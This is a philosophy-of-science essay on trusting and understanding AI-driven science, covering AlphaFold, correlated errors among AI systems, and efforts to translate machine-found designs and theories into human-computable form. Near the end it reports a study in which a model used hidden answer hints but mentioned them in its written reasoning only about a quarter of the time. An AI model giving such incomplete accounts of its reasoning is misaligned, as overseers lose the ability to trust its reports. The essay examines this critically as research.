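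In some instruments, a physical process connects the reading to the thing being measured. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas, an electric field turns this into an avalanche of electrons, and the counter registers the charge. People can rely on such a process before they understand it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody in his time could properly explain how lenses bend light. A computer running a neural network is a physical device too, but the network's answer depends on the function it has learned, and no law of nature connects that function to the proteins or storms it makes predictions about.

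Other instruments, such as simulations, carry out procedures that people designed. Duede, siding with Frigg and Reiss, thinks it is acceptable that nobody can repeat a simulation's arithmetic, because people chose every procedure for reasons they can state and others can question. People know a network's arithmetic just as well, but not what principles it follows, if any, or where those principles stop working.

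Duede explains how experts differ with the example of a mathematician who tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist cannot follow the proof, but he knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other specialists have reviewed her work. Duede calls these higher-order reasons, meaning reasons to think that good reasons exist. They justify the physicist's trust only because the proof exists and somebody can evaluate it, which is Hardwig's point about how the chain must end. Even if there are reasons for a network's outputs, nobody can examine them, so the physicist cannot justify trusting the network in the same way.

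Duede suggests that scientists could gain confidence in neural networks by experimenting on them as they do on nature, though he thinks the methods are still immature. The weather researchers who removed strong hurricanes from a model's training data did something like this, and found one of the model's limits without reading its rules.

His argument is about networks that predict and classify. AI systems that write proofs are in a better position, because a proof contains the first-order reasons and a mathematician or a proof checker can evaluate them. Whoever found the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts in October did to an AI system what French did to Feynman. In that respect, the system resembles a human expert, although it writes much faster than people can read. A system that gave a forecast with a page of fluent reasons would be harder to compare to an expert, since the reasons might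 have nothing to do with how it arrived at the forecast and might not support it.

### A trilemma about AlphaFold

In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), the philosopher Daria Zakharova presents three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true.

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. Predictions that nobody has confirmed by experiment are not scientific knowledge, unless they follow from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
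3. Scientific knowledge cannot be *strongly opaque*, meaning that no human knows it and no human has any way of getting at it.

These claims conflict because no laboratory has confirmed most of AlphaFold's predictions, and nobody can tell what principle it uses to make them. Zakharova keeps the claim that AlphaFold can produce knowledge, because biologists use its predictions much as they use experimental results. She also keeps the claim that unconfirmed predictions count as knowledge only if they follow from a known theory. Scientists know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because a known theory predicts it. Someone with a knack for guessing future Nobel Prize discoveries would not have this kind of knowledge, however good their record.

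Zakharova gives up the claim that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who thinks it belongs to science as a social system and not to the minds of individual scientists. For Bird, something counts as knowledge if it takes the form of a claim, the system can filter out falsehoods, and others can use it in further work. A book in a library can contain knowledge that nobody currently has in their head. Zakharova goes further than Bird and concludes that a principle of protein folding inside AlphaFold could be part of what science knows, even if no human could ever read it.

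All of this depends on AlphaFold having found such a principle. Zakharova assumes it has, but admits that it might use shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits gives us reason to doubt that assumption, because anyone who judged it by its predictions of position would have wrongly concluded that it had learned Newton's law.

It would be easier to give up the claim that unconfirmed predictions need a known theory. Zakharova defends it partly by comparing AlphaFold's record to a lottery. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still does not know that their own ticket will lose. But every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, whereas AlphaFold works from the sequence of the particular protein and gives a confidence score for each part of the predicted shape. That makes its predictions more like a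 doctor's diagnosis than a guess based only on the overall odds.

The objection from hand computation depends little on whether people call the hidden principle knowledge. Even if it counts as collective scientific knowledge, no scientist can consult it to find out why a prediction failed, whereas a reader who finds a mistake in a library book can see what the author got wrong.

### Is losing understanding normal?

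Heidari and Mohseni also treat understanding as collective, but they require human members of the community to hold it between them. This is their answer to the objection that scientists normally depend on others. When scientists depend on a human expert, they argue, someone still understands, and others can question that person, contest what they say and hold them to account. When scientists depend on an AI system whose output no human understands, nobody in the community has the understanding. In reply to Ortmann, they say that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding for its own sake.

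That answer leaves much of Ortmann's position intact. If reliability is enough for knowledge, people can reasonably believe what a well-tested system predicts, though they lose something else that science is for. A patient who wants a drug that works may not mind. The point about questioning is more useful against Ortmann, because questioning experts also makes their results more reliable. For example, physicists had the wrong two-loop coefficient until Petermann rechecked the integrals.

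Heidari and Mohseni reply to the objection that science is always losing understanding. They accept that understanding comes in degrees and that nobody has all of it, and they ask whether a practice moves the community towards it or away from it. They see a risk that AI will move the community away, because the understanding that individuals lost in the past usually passed to specialists, whereas AI systems can take over even the judging of results.

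One exception is Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. Production stopped in 1989, and when the government needed more about a decade later, most of the experts had left and the records were poor. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was not right. They eventually discovered that the original material had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The people who first made Fogbank had never known that the impurity mattered, so even they had not fully understood their process.

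This supports the objection, since people lost a skill and the world carried on. But they recovered it only because engineers could analyse the old material, compare it with the new and work out what had changed. Heidari and Mohseni's definition of understanding includes this ability to carry on without a particular AI system. If a company withdrew the only system that could run a machine-only theory, people could perhaps train another on the same data. They could not tell whether it had learned the same theory, because two networks with identical track records can make different predictions about new cases.

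The claim that AI systems can take over judging whether predictions are right is so far mostly a warning. People still ran the contest that AlphaFold 2 won, and forecasts can be checked against the actual weather.

### AI systems checking one another

If AI systems can do the judging, perhaps several of them could check one another, as human experts do, but each extra system would only make the chain longer, as in Hardwig's remark about asking more doctors. Unlike a chain of doctors, a chain of AI systems may not end with somebody who has the evidence, which is a further reason for the partly independent check that Heidari and Mohseni ask for.

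Agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the systems tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems each get one yes-or-no question in 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on one question in 400, and an answer they agree on will be wrong about 0.3 percent of the time. Now suppose that four-fifths of each system's errors come from a fault they share, such as the same mistake in their training data. An answer they agree on will then be wrong about 4 percent of the time, which is hardly better than the 5 percent for one system alone. Adding ten more systems with the same fault would not help, because they would repeat the shared errors.

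Systems with different designs can have the same weakness. Koskinen quotes Brown and his colleagues as finding that the toaster patch worked whatever type of classifier they attacked. Because the patch was designed to fool classifiers, this finding does not show how often different systems make the same mistake on ordinary pictures.

Human experts are not always independent either, as Feynman and Schwinger showed when they agreed on the wrong number. The best model for AI systems may be the check on the five-loop coefficient by Volkov and Aoyama's group. To check one another this way, AI systems would need to use different methods and data that did not share the same errors, and work without seeing each other's answers. Their developers should not all gain from the same result, and the independent auditing bodies Peters suggests would help with this.

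People would also need to check whether the systems were independent, which they can do only by measuring how often the systems are wrong together on questions with known answers. Where nobody knows any answers, people can only guess whether the systems are independent. Systems that are independent on familiar questions might still share a fault on unfamiliar ones, just as the 98 biased integrals appeared only at five loops.

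Independent systems could lower the chance of error, but they would still not give people everything they got from a human expert, because their agreement would not explain anything and none of them could be held to account. They would be more useful if one system could point to the step where another went wrong, and if that step were small enough for a person to check. People would then be in the position French was in with Feynman's calculation, even if a machine had found the mistake for them. That requires a theory whose calculations break down into steps people can follow.

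## Can a machine's theory be turned into one that humans can compute with?

In 1926 wave mechanics gave physicists the same energy levels for hydrogen as matrix mechanics, in a form that many more of them could use. Advocates of machine-made theories can hope for a similar change. If an AI system produced a theory that no human could follow, people might translate it, perhaps with the help of another AI system, into one they could work with. They would then be in the same position as Pauli and Schrödinger, who could compute with a theory before anyone agreed on what it meant.

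Here, translating a machine's theory succeeds if a person can then derive some of its predictions without the machine. Some is enough because human theories also make predictions that nobody can derive by hand, such as the proton's mass. Doing a network's arithmetic by hand doesn't count as deriving a prediction.

### Theseus

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to look for new ways of entangling photons. As he recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it randomly combined simulations of the lasers, beam splitters and other equipment in his laboratory and calculated the quantum state each combination would produce. In one design all the photons came from a single crystal, but the program had arranged their paths so that they seemed to have passed through two. Krenn and his colleagues published an explanation of this trick in 2017.

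Scientific American reports that the team needed days or even weeks to make sense of the output of this program, called MELVIN. According to Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn began looking for a better way to learn from such programs in about 2019, and realized he couldn't say what scientific understanding was. He found an answer in de Regt's work on intelligibility, the ability to see roughly what a theory implies without calculating exactly. Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues then built Theseus, a program meant to produce designs that people could extend to new cases themselves (*Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*, 2020).

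Theseus represents an experiment with dots and lines.

1. Each dot is a path that a photon can take. A line between two dots is a source that may send a pair of photons down those two paths. The colour at each end of the line gives a property of the photon there, such as its polarization, and a number on the line, its weight, sets how much that source contributes.
2. The program starts with every possible line. Four paths and two colours give 24.
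3. It adjusts the weights until the experiment produces something close to the quantum state that the physicists want.
4. It removes a line and adjusts the weights again, and repeats this for as long as the result stays good enough.

Suppose four lines are left. Blue lines, for horizontal polarization, join *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, and red lines, for vertical polarization, join *a* to *c* and *b* to *d*. The physicists count only the events in which each path delivers exactly one photon, which requires a set of lines that touches every dot once. The two blue lines do this, and so do the two red ones, but a blue line and a red line always share a dot, so they can't go together. Anyone can therefore work out with a pencil in a minute that the photons come out all horizontal or all vertical, in a four-photon version of the entangled pairs in Bell's experiments.

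Theseus also found a new design. Physicists wanted six photons that share one of three values, but a mathematical argument showed that their sources could not produce this state perfectly, because unwanted combinations always appear. Theseus started from a diagram of 135 lines and reduced it to one with three wanted combinations, each with weight *w*, and one unwanted combination with weight *w*³. Probabilities are proportional to the squares of the weights. If *w* is 1/2, the unwanted combination turns up 1/16 as often as each wanted one, or in about 2 percent of events. If *w* is 1/4, it turns up in about 0.1 percent, but the wanted events are also four times rarer. The researchers could see from the diagram, without further calculations, how to get the same effect with more photons and more values.

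Theseus restored people's ability to derive what one of its designs will do and to use the idea on a new problem. People could already check any design, because physicists can simulate it with ordinary quantum mechanics or build it.

But Theseus's answers needed less translation than it might seem, because the program searched within a theory that people wrote in the 1920s and used a notation that Krenn and others had worked out before they built it. Its success shows that people can make a machine give its answers in a form that suits them, but it is much weaker evidence that they could translate a theory with new concepts.

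The same approach has since spread to more problems. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and Krenn released a free program that handles a wider range of laboratory equipment (*Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus*, 2022). A later system from the group writes a short program that gives the designs for a whole family of states, so that people can read the pattern off the code. According to Physics World, this system sometimes fails to find a solution and can't guarantee that the state it produces matches the target.

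### Gravitational-wave detectors

Krenn has had more trouble explaining a program's designs for gravitational-wave detectors. LIGO, the American observatory, sends laser light down two arms four kilometres long and looks for tiny changes in their lengths. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters whose settings let it imitate a huge number of layouts. The program, Urania, adjusted up to several hundred settings at a time and removed parts that made no difference, which took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. For a fair comparison, the team first optimized more than 50 settings of LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade designed by people.

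The team simplified and explained three of the designs that beat Voyager. There are 50 such designs according to the paper's text and 59 according to one of its figures.

Most of the designs the team examined share one idea, which a reader who knows a little about waves can follow without a computer. In LIGO, a single laser shines on a beam splitter at the corner, which sends light down both arms. In the new layout, two lasers feed the arms separately, and the light meets at the corner beam splitter, which has two outputs. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the laser light in the two outputs has opposite signs, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign in both. A mirror over one output sends its light back to join the other, so the laser light cancels and the signals add.

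To explain one of the three designs, meant for observing the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars, the team settled for a simpler version with half the sensitivity. The number of events a detector is expected to observe grows with the cube of its sensitivity. The full design could observe about 69 times as many as the optimized Voyager, so by that rule the simplified one would observe only about 9 times as many.

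Krenn and Champion give a more pessimistic account of the designs than the original paper did. They write that after half a year of analysis the team still lacked the big picture, and that "one can compute the designs by hand and with software" without understanding why they work. People could still run and check these designs, which obey well-known optics. The team recovered part of the ability to apply them, since other physicists can now use the two-laser trick elsewhere. Even the designs that nobody has explained meet the standard of the historical premise, because people can compute with them.

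Knowing the theory also helped the team catch bad designs. When they tested the sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program put narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies. Some of the simplified designs had very short cavities, where light bounces between two mirrors, and heat in the mirror coatings made those designs too noisy. The team raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimized the designs again. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* quotes a description of the human role as "a lot of baby-sitting". If only machines could use the theory, people might not know what to watch for.

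### Four grandmasters

Chess offers a test in which the machine's knowledge did start out foreign. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Lisa Schut and her colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, looked inside its network for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero through example positions and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

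They then tried to teach some of these concepts to four of the world's leading grandmasters. The players first solved a set of positions without help, then saw AlphaZero's choices and the lines of play behind them, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often on the final set than on the first.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. All four players had the lessons, so there was no control group to show how much they would have improved just from warming up or getting easier positions in the last round. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. The world's best chess players may also learn from examples that would mean nothing to anyone else.

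If the effect is real, the lessons restored a little of the ability to apply the machine's theory, because the players chose better moves in positions they had not studied with AlphaZero. The lessons did not restore the ability to run AlphaZero, since no grandmaster can work out how it would score a position. Carter describes a similar pattern in chess as a whole, where grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study chess programs' moves, yet often can't fully understand them.

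### Getting equations out of a network

A formula would be a better translation than a set of examples, because anyone can compute with it. To get one, researchers usually train a network, record what one part of it does with many inputs, and apply symbolic regression to those records. This is the formula search that Vafa and colleagues ran on their orbit network.

Suppose the network gives a force of 16 at distance 1, 4 at distance 2 and 1 at distance 4. The formula 16/*r*² fits all three values exactly. So does 16/*r*² + (*r* − 1)(*r* − 2)(*r* − 4), because the extra part is zero at those distances. At distance 3, the first formula gives an attraction of 1.78 and the second gives a repulsion of 0.22. The search program is therefore biased toward short formulas, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee the right answer.

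The best-known success is from 2022, when Pablo Lemos and his colleagues trained a network on about 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and their larger moons. Symbolic regression on the trained network gave Newton's law of gravitation, and they also estimated the masses of the bodies with the same method. A person can do everything with that formula that Clairaut could, so this translation restored all three abilities.

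The researchers built the network to treat all places and directions alike and to obey Newton's second and third laws, so it only had to find the force. They also knew what the answer should look like. Vafa and colleagues built far less of this structure into their network, and symbolic regression failed to recover Newton's law of gravitation from it. So the formula depends heavily on what people build into the network, and with a new theory nobody would know in advance whether they had built in the right things.

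Physicists have also obtained new formulas from machines. *AI Is Designing Bizarre New Physics Experiments That Actually Work* (Ananthaswamy, 2025) mentions one for the clumping of dark matter, the unseen matter that makes up most of the mass in the universe. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and his colleagues extracted a formula of this kind from a network trained on simulations. On data unlike the training data, the formula was more accurate than the network. It came with no explanation of why dark matter should obey it, but people can compute with it, as physicists once did with Planck's early formula for the light from hot bodies.

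By 2026 AI systems could also skip the extraction step and propose a formula directly. Physicists studying gluons with GPT-5.2 Pro had calculated the first few cases themselves, and the model then suggested a shorter general formula that they could compare with their results. The formula needed no translation because the model had worked in the physicists' notation from the beginning.

### Calculus for cats

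Schwartz expects translation to fail as machines improve. Krenn and other researchers had suggested that a machine that understands something should be able to pass it on to a person. This resembles a saying often attributed to Ernest Rutherford, that you don't understand an idea unless you can explain it to a child. Schwartz answers that a child and a Nobel laureate have practically the same brain, and that nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat. He adds that people value symmetries and good notation because these make physics easier for them. A machine might rely on more powerful concepts that no human could ever learn.

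The comparison with cats is too pessimistic about people. A cat can't learn any calculus, but people regularly learn to use ideas their predecessors couldn't. Better notation, such as Feynman's diagrams, is a large part of how they do it. To meet the test here, a person has to derive only some of a theory's predictions, so being able to compute with one part of the theory would be enough.

Schwartz argues, more plausibly, that a network's value lies in how much it outperforms the features people can extract from it, as with the top quarks. The detector that lost half its sensitivity fits his description, but the dark-matter formula does not, because it outperformed its network on unfamiliar data. Translation can therefore lose either some of the network's skill or a quirk of its training data.

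Even where Schwartz is right, a partial translation would be useful. If it captured half of what a machine's theory could do, people might use it to check that theory where the two overlap, as they check lattice calculations against simplified cases of quantum chromodynamics. They would need to be able to tell where the translation stopped being accurate.

### Rules with no shortcut

A person may know all of a theory's rules and still be unable to work out most of its predictions. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls this computational irreducibility. A system is irreducible if finding out what it will do takes as much work as following it step by step.

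His favourite example, rule 30, is a pattern of black and white cells in rows. A cell in the new row is black in two cases:

- the cell above and to the left is black, and the other two of the three cells above it are white;
- the cell above and to the left is white, and at least one of the other two is black.

Write 1 for black and 0 for white, and start with a single black cell. The next rows are

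111
11001
1101111
110010001

The middle cells, starting with the first row, are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the sequence continues to look random. To find the middle cell after 100 steps, a person can fill in about 10,000 cells, which takes less than six hours at two seconds each. A million steps would require filling in about a trillion cells, which would take more than 60,000 years.

Other rules do have shortcuts. In rule 90, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. Starting from one black cell, the row after 1,024 steps has exactly two black cells, each 1,024 places from the middle. A person can prove this with a little algebra, without drawing the rows in between.

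Wolfram thinks irreducible systems always contain pockets of reducibility, which are aspects that have shortcuts, and that science mostly studies these. He trained a network of about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a system of the same kind as rule 30. The network predicted the simple regions well and got the complicated ones only roughly right.

This limits translation, because if there is no shortcut to rule 30's millionth row, no rewriting of the rule would give people that row. They can still state the rule in a few lines, run its first hundred rows and check a machine's work on them. That leaves them better off than they are with the lattice calculation of the proton's mass. Irreducibility applies equally to AI systems, so it can't explain why a machine could run a theory that people couldn't, except that the machine is faster.

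It is also uncertain how much of nature is irreducible. In 2019, Wolfram offered prizes for work on rule 30, and one of his questions was whether there is a shortcut for computing its middle column. So the irreducibility of even his standard example was a conjecture.

An AI model that predicts something faster than any step-by-step simulation must use a shortcut, as the AI weather models do. The obstacle to turning such a model into a theory people can compute with is therefore the shortcut's size. It may take millions of numbers to write down, and nobody knows whether a shorter version exists.

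### Checking the translation

If an AI system produced a machine-only theory and then a simple version for people, people might have to trust the system that the two agree. *The Industrialization of Research* warns of a dependency "from which there is no obvious exit", in which people need AI to explain theories as well as to generate them. Others see AI explanations as the solution. Carter wants a "translation layer" between human and AI science. Krenn and Champion propose a Teacher AI that would explain new ideas with diagrams and examples, answer questions and set exercises.

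If people use the translation in place of the machine's theory, it doesn't matter whether the translation is faithful, because they can compute with it, check it and apply it like any other theory. Newton's law is right about the planets whether or not the network that Lemos and his colleagues trained was using it, and people can test the law against observations.

Differences between a machine's theory and its simpler translation matter a good deal if people keep using the machine's predictions and treat the translation as their reason to believe them. Suppose the two agree in 95 percent of cases. People could have used the translation alone in those cases. They need the machine for the other 5 percent, where the translation gives them no reason to believe it.

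People can measure how well the translation's predictions agree with the machine's without asking the AI system's opinion. They can work out a prediction from the translation, get one from the machine, and compare the numbers. But like any track record, these comparisons are weak evidence about unusual cases, and they can't show that the machine reaches its answers for the reasons given in the translation.

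An AI system's explanation of its own reasoning is poor evidence that its theory can be turned into one humans can compute with. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into questions for their model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may mention more of what they use, but a reader can't tell from the explanation alone whether it leaves something out.

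Experiments on the design itself are better evidence, where people can do them. One of the three detectors, meant for supernovae, contains mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each. Krenn and colleagues explained that light pushing on these mirrors amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. They tested the explanation by rerunning the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move, and the amplification disappeared.

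Even explanations written by humans need such tests. The paper attributes the general-purpose detector's low noise largely to a three-kilometre cavity that exploits an effect of light on the mirrors in the arms. *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Caltech Experimental Gravity, where two of the paper's three authors work, credits a different mechanism, which widens the range of frequencies the detector can measure. The paper supports its explanation with calculations that anyone can repeat, because the simulator is open to everybody and people wrote the physics in it.

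With a machine-only theory, people would have no such simulator. They could still give those learning the theory a test like the one the grandmasters took, but it would ask them to predict the results of experiments that neither they nor the machine had seen, and their predictions would be checked against the actual results. If they passed without the machine's help, they would have learned something true, even if it was not quite the machine's theory.
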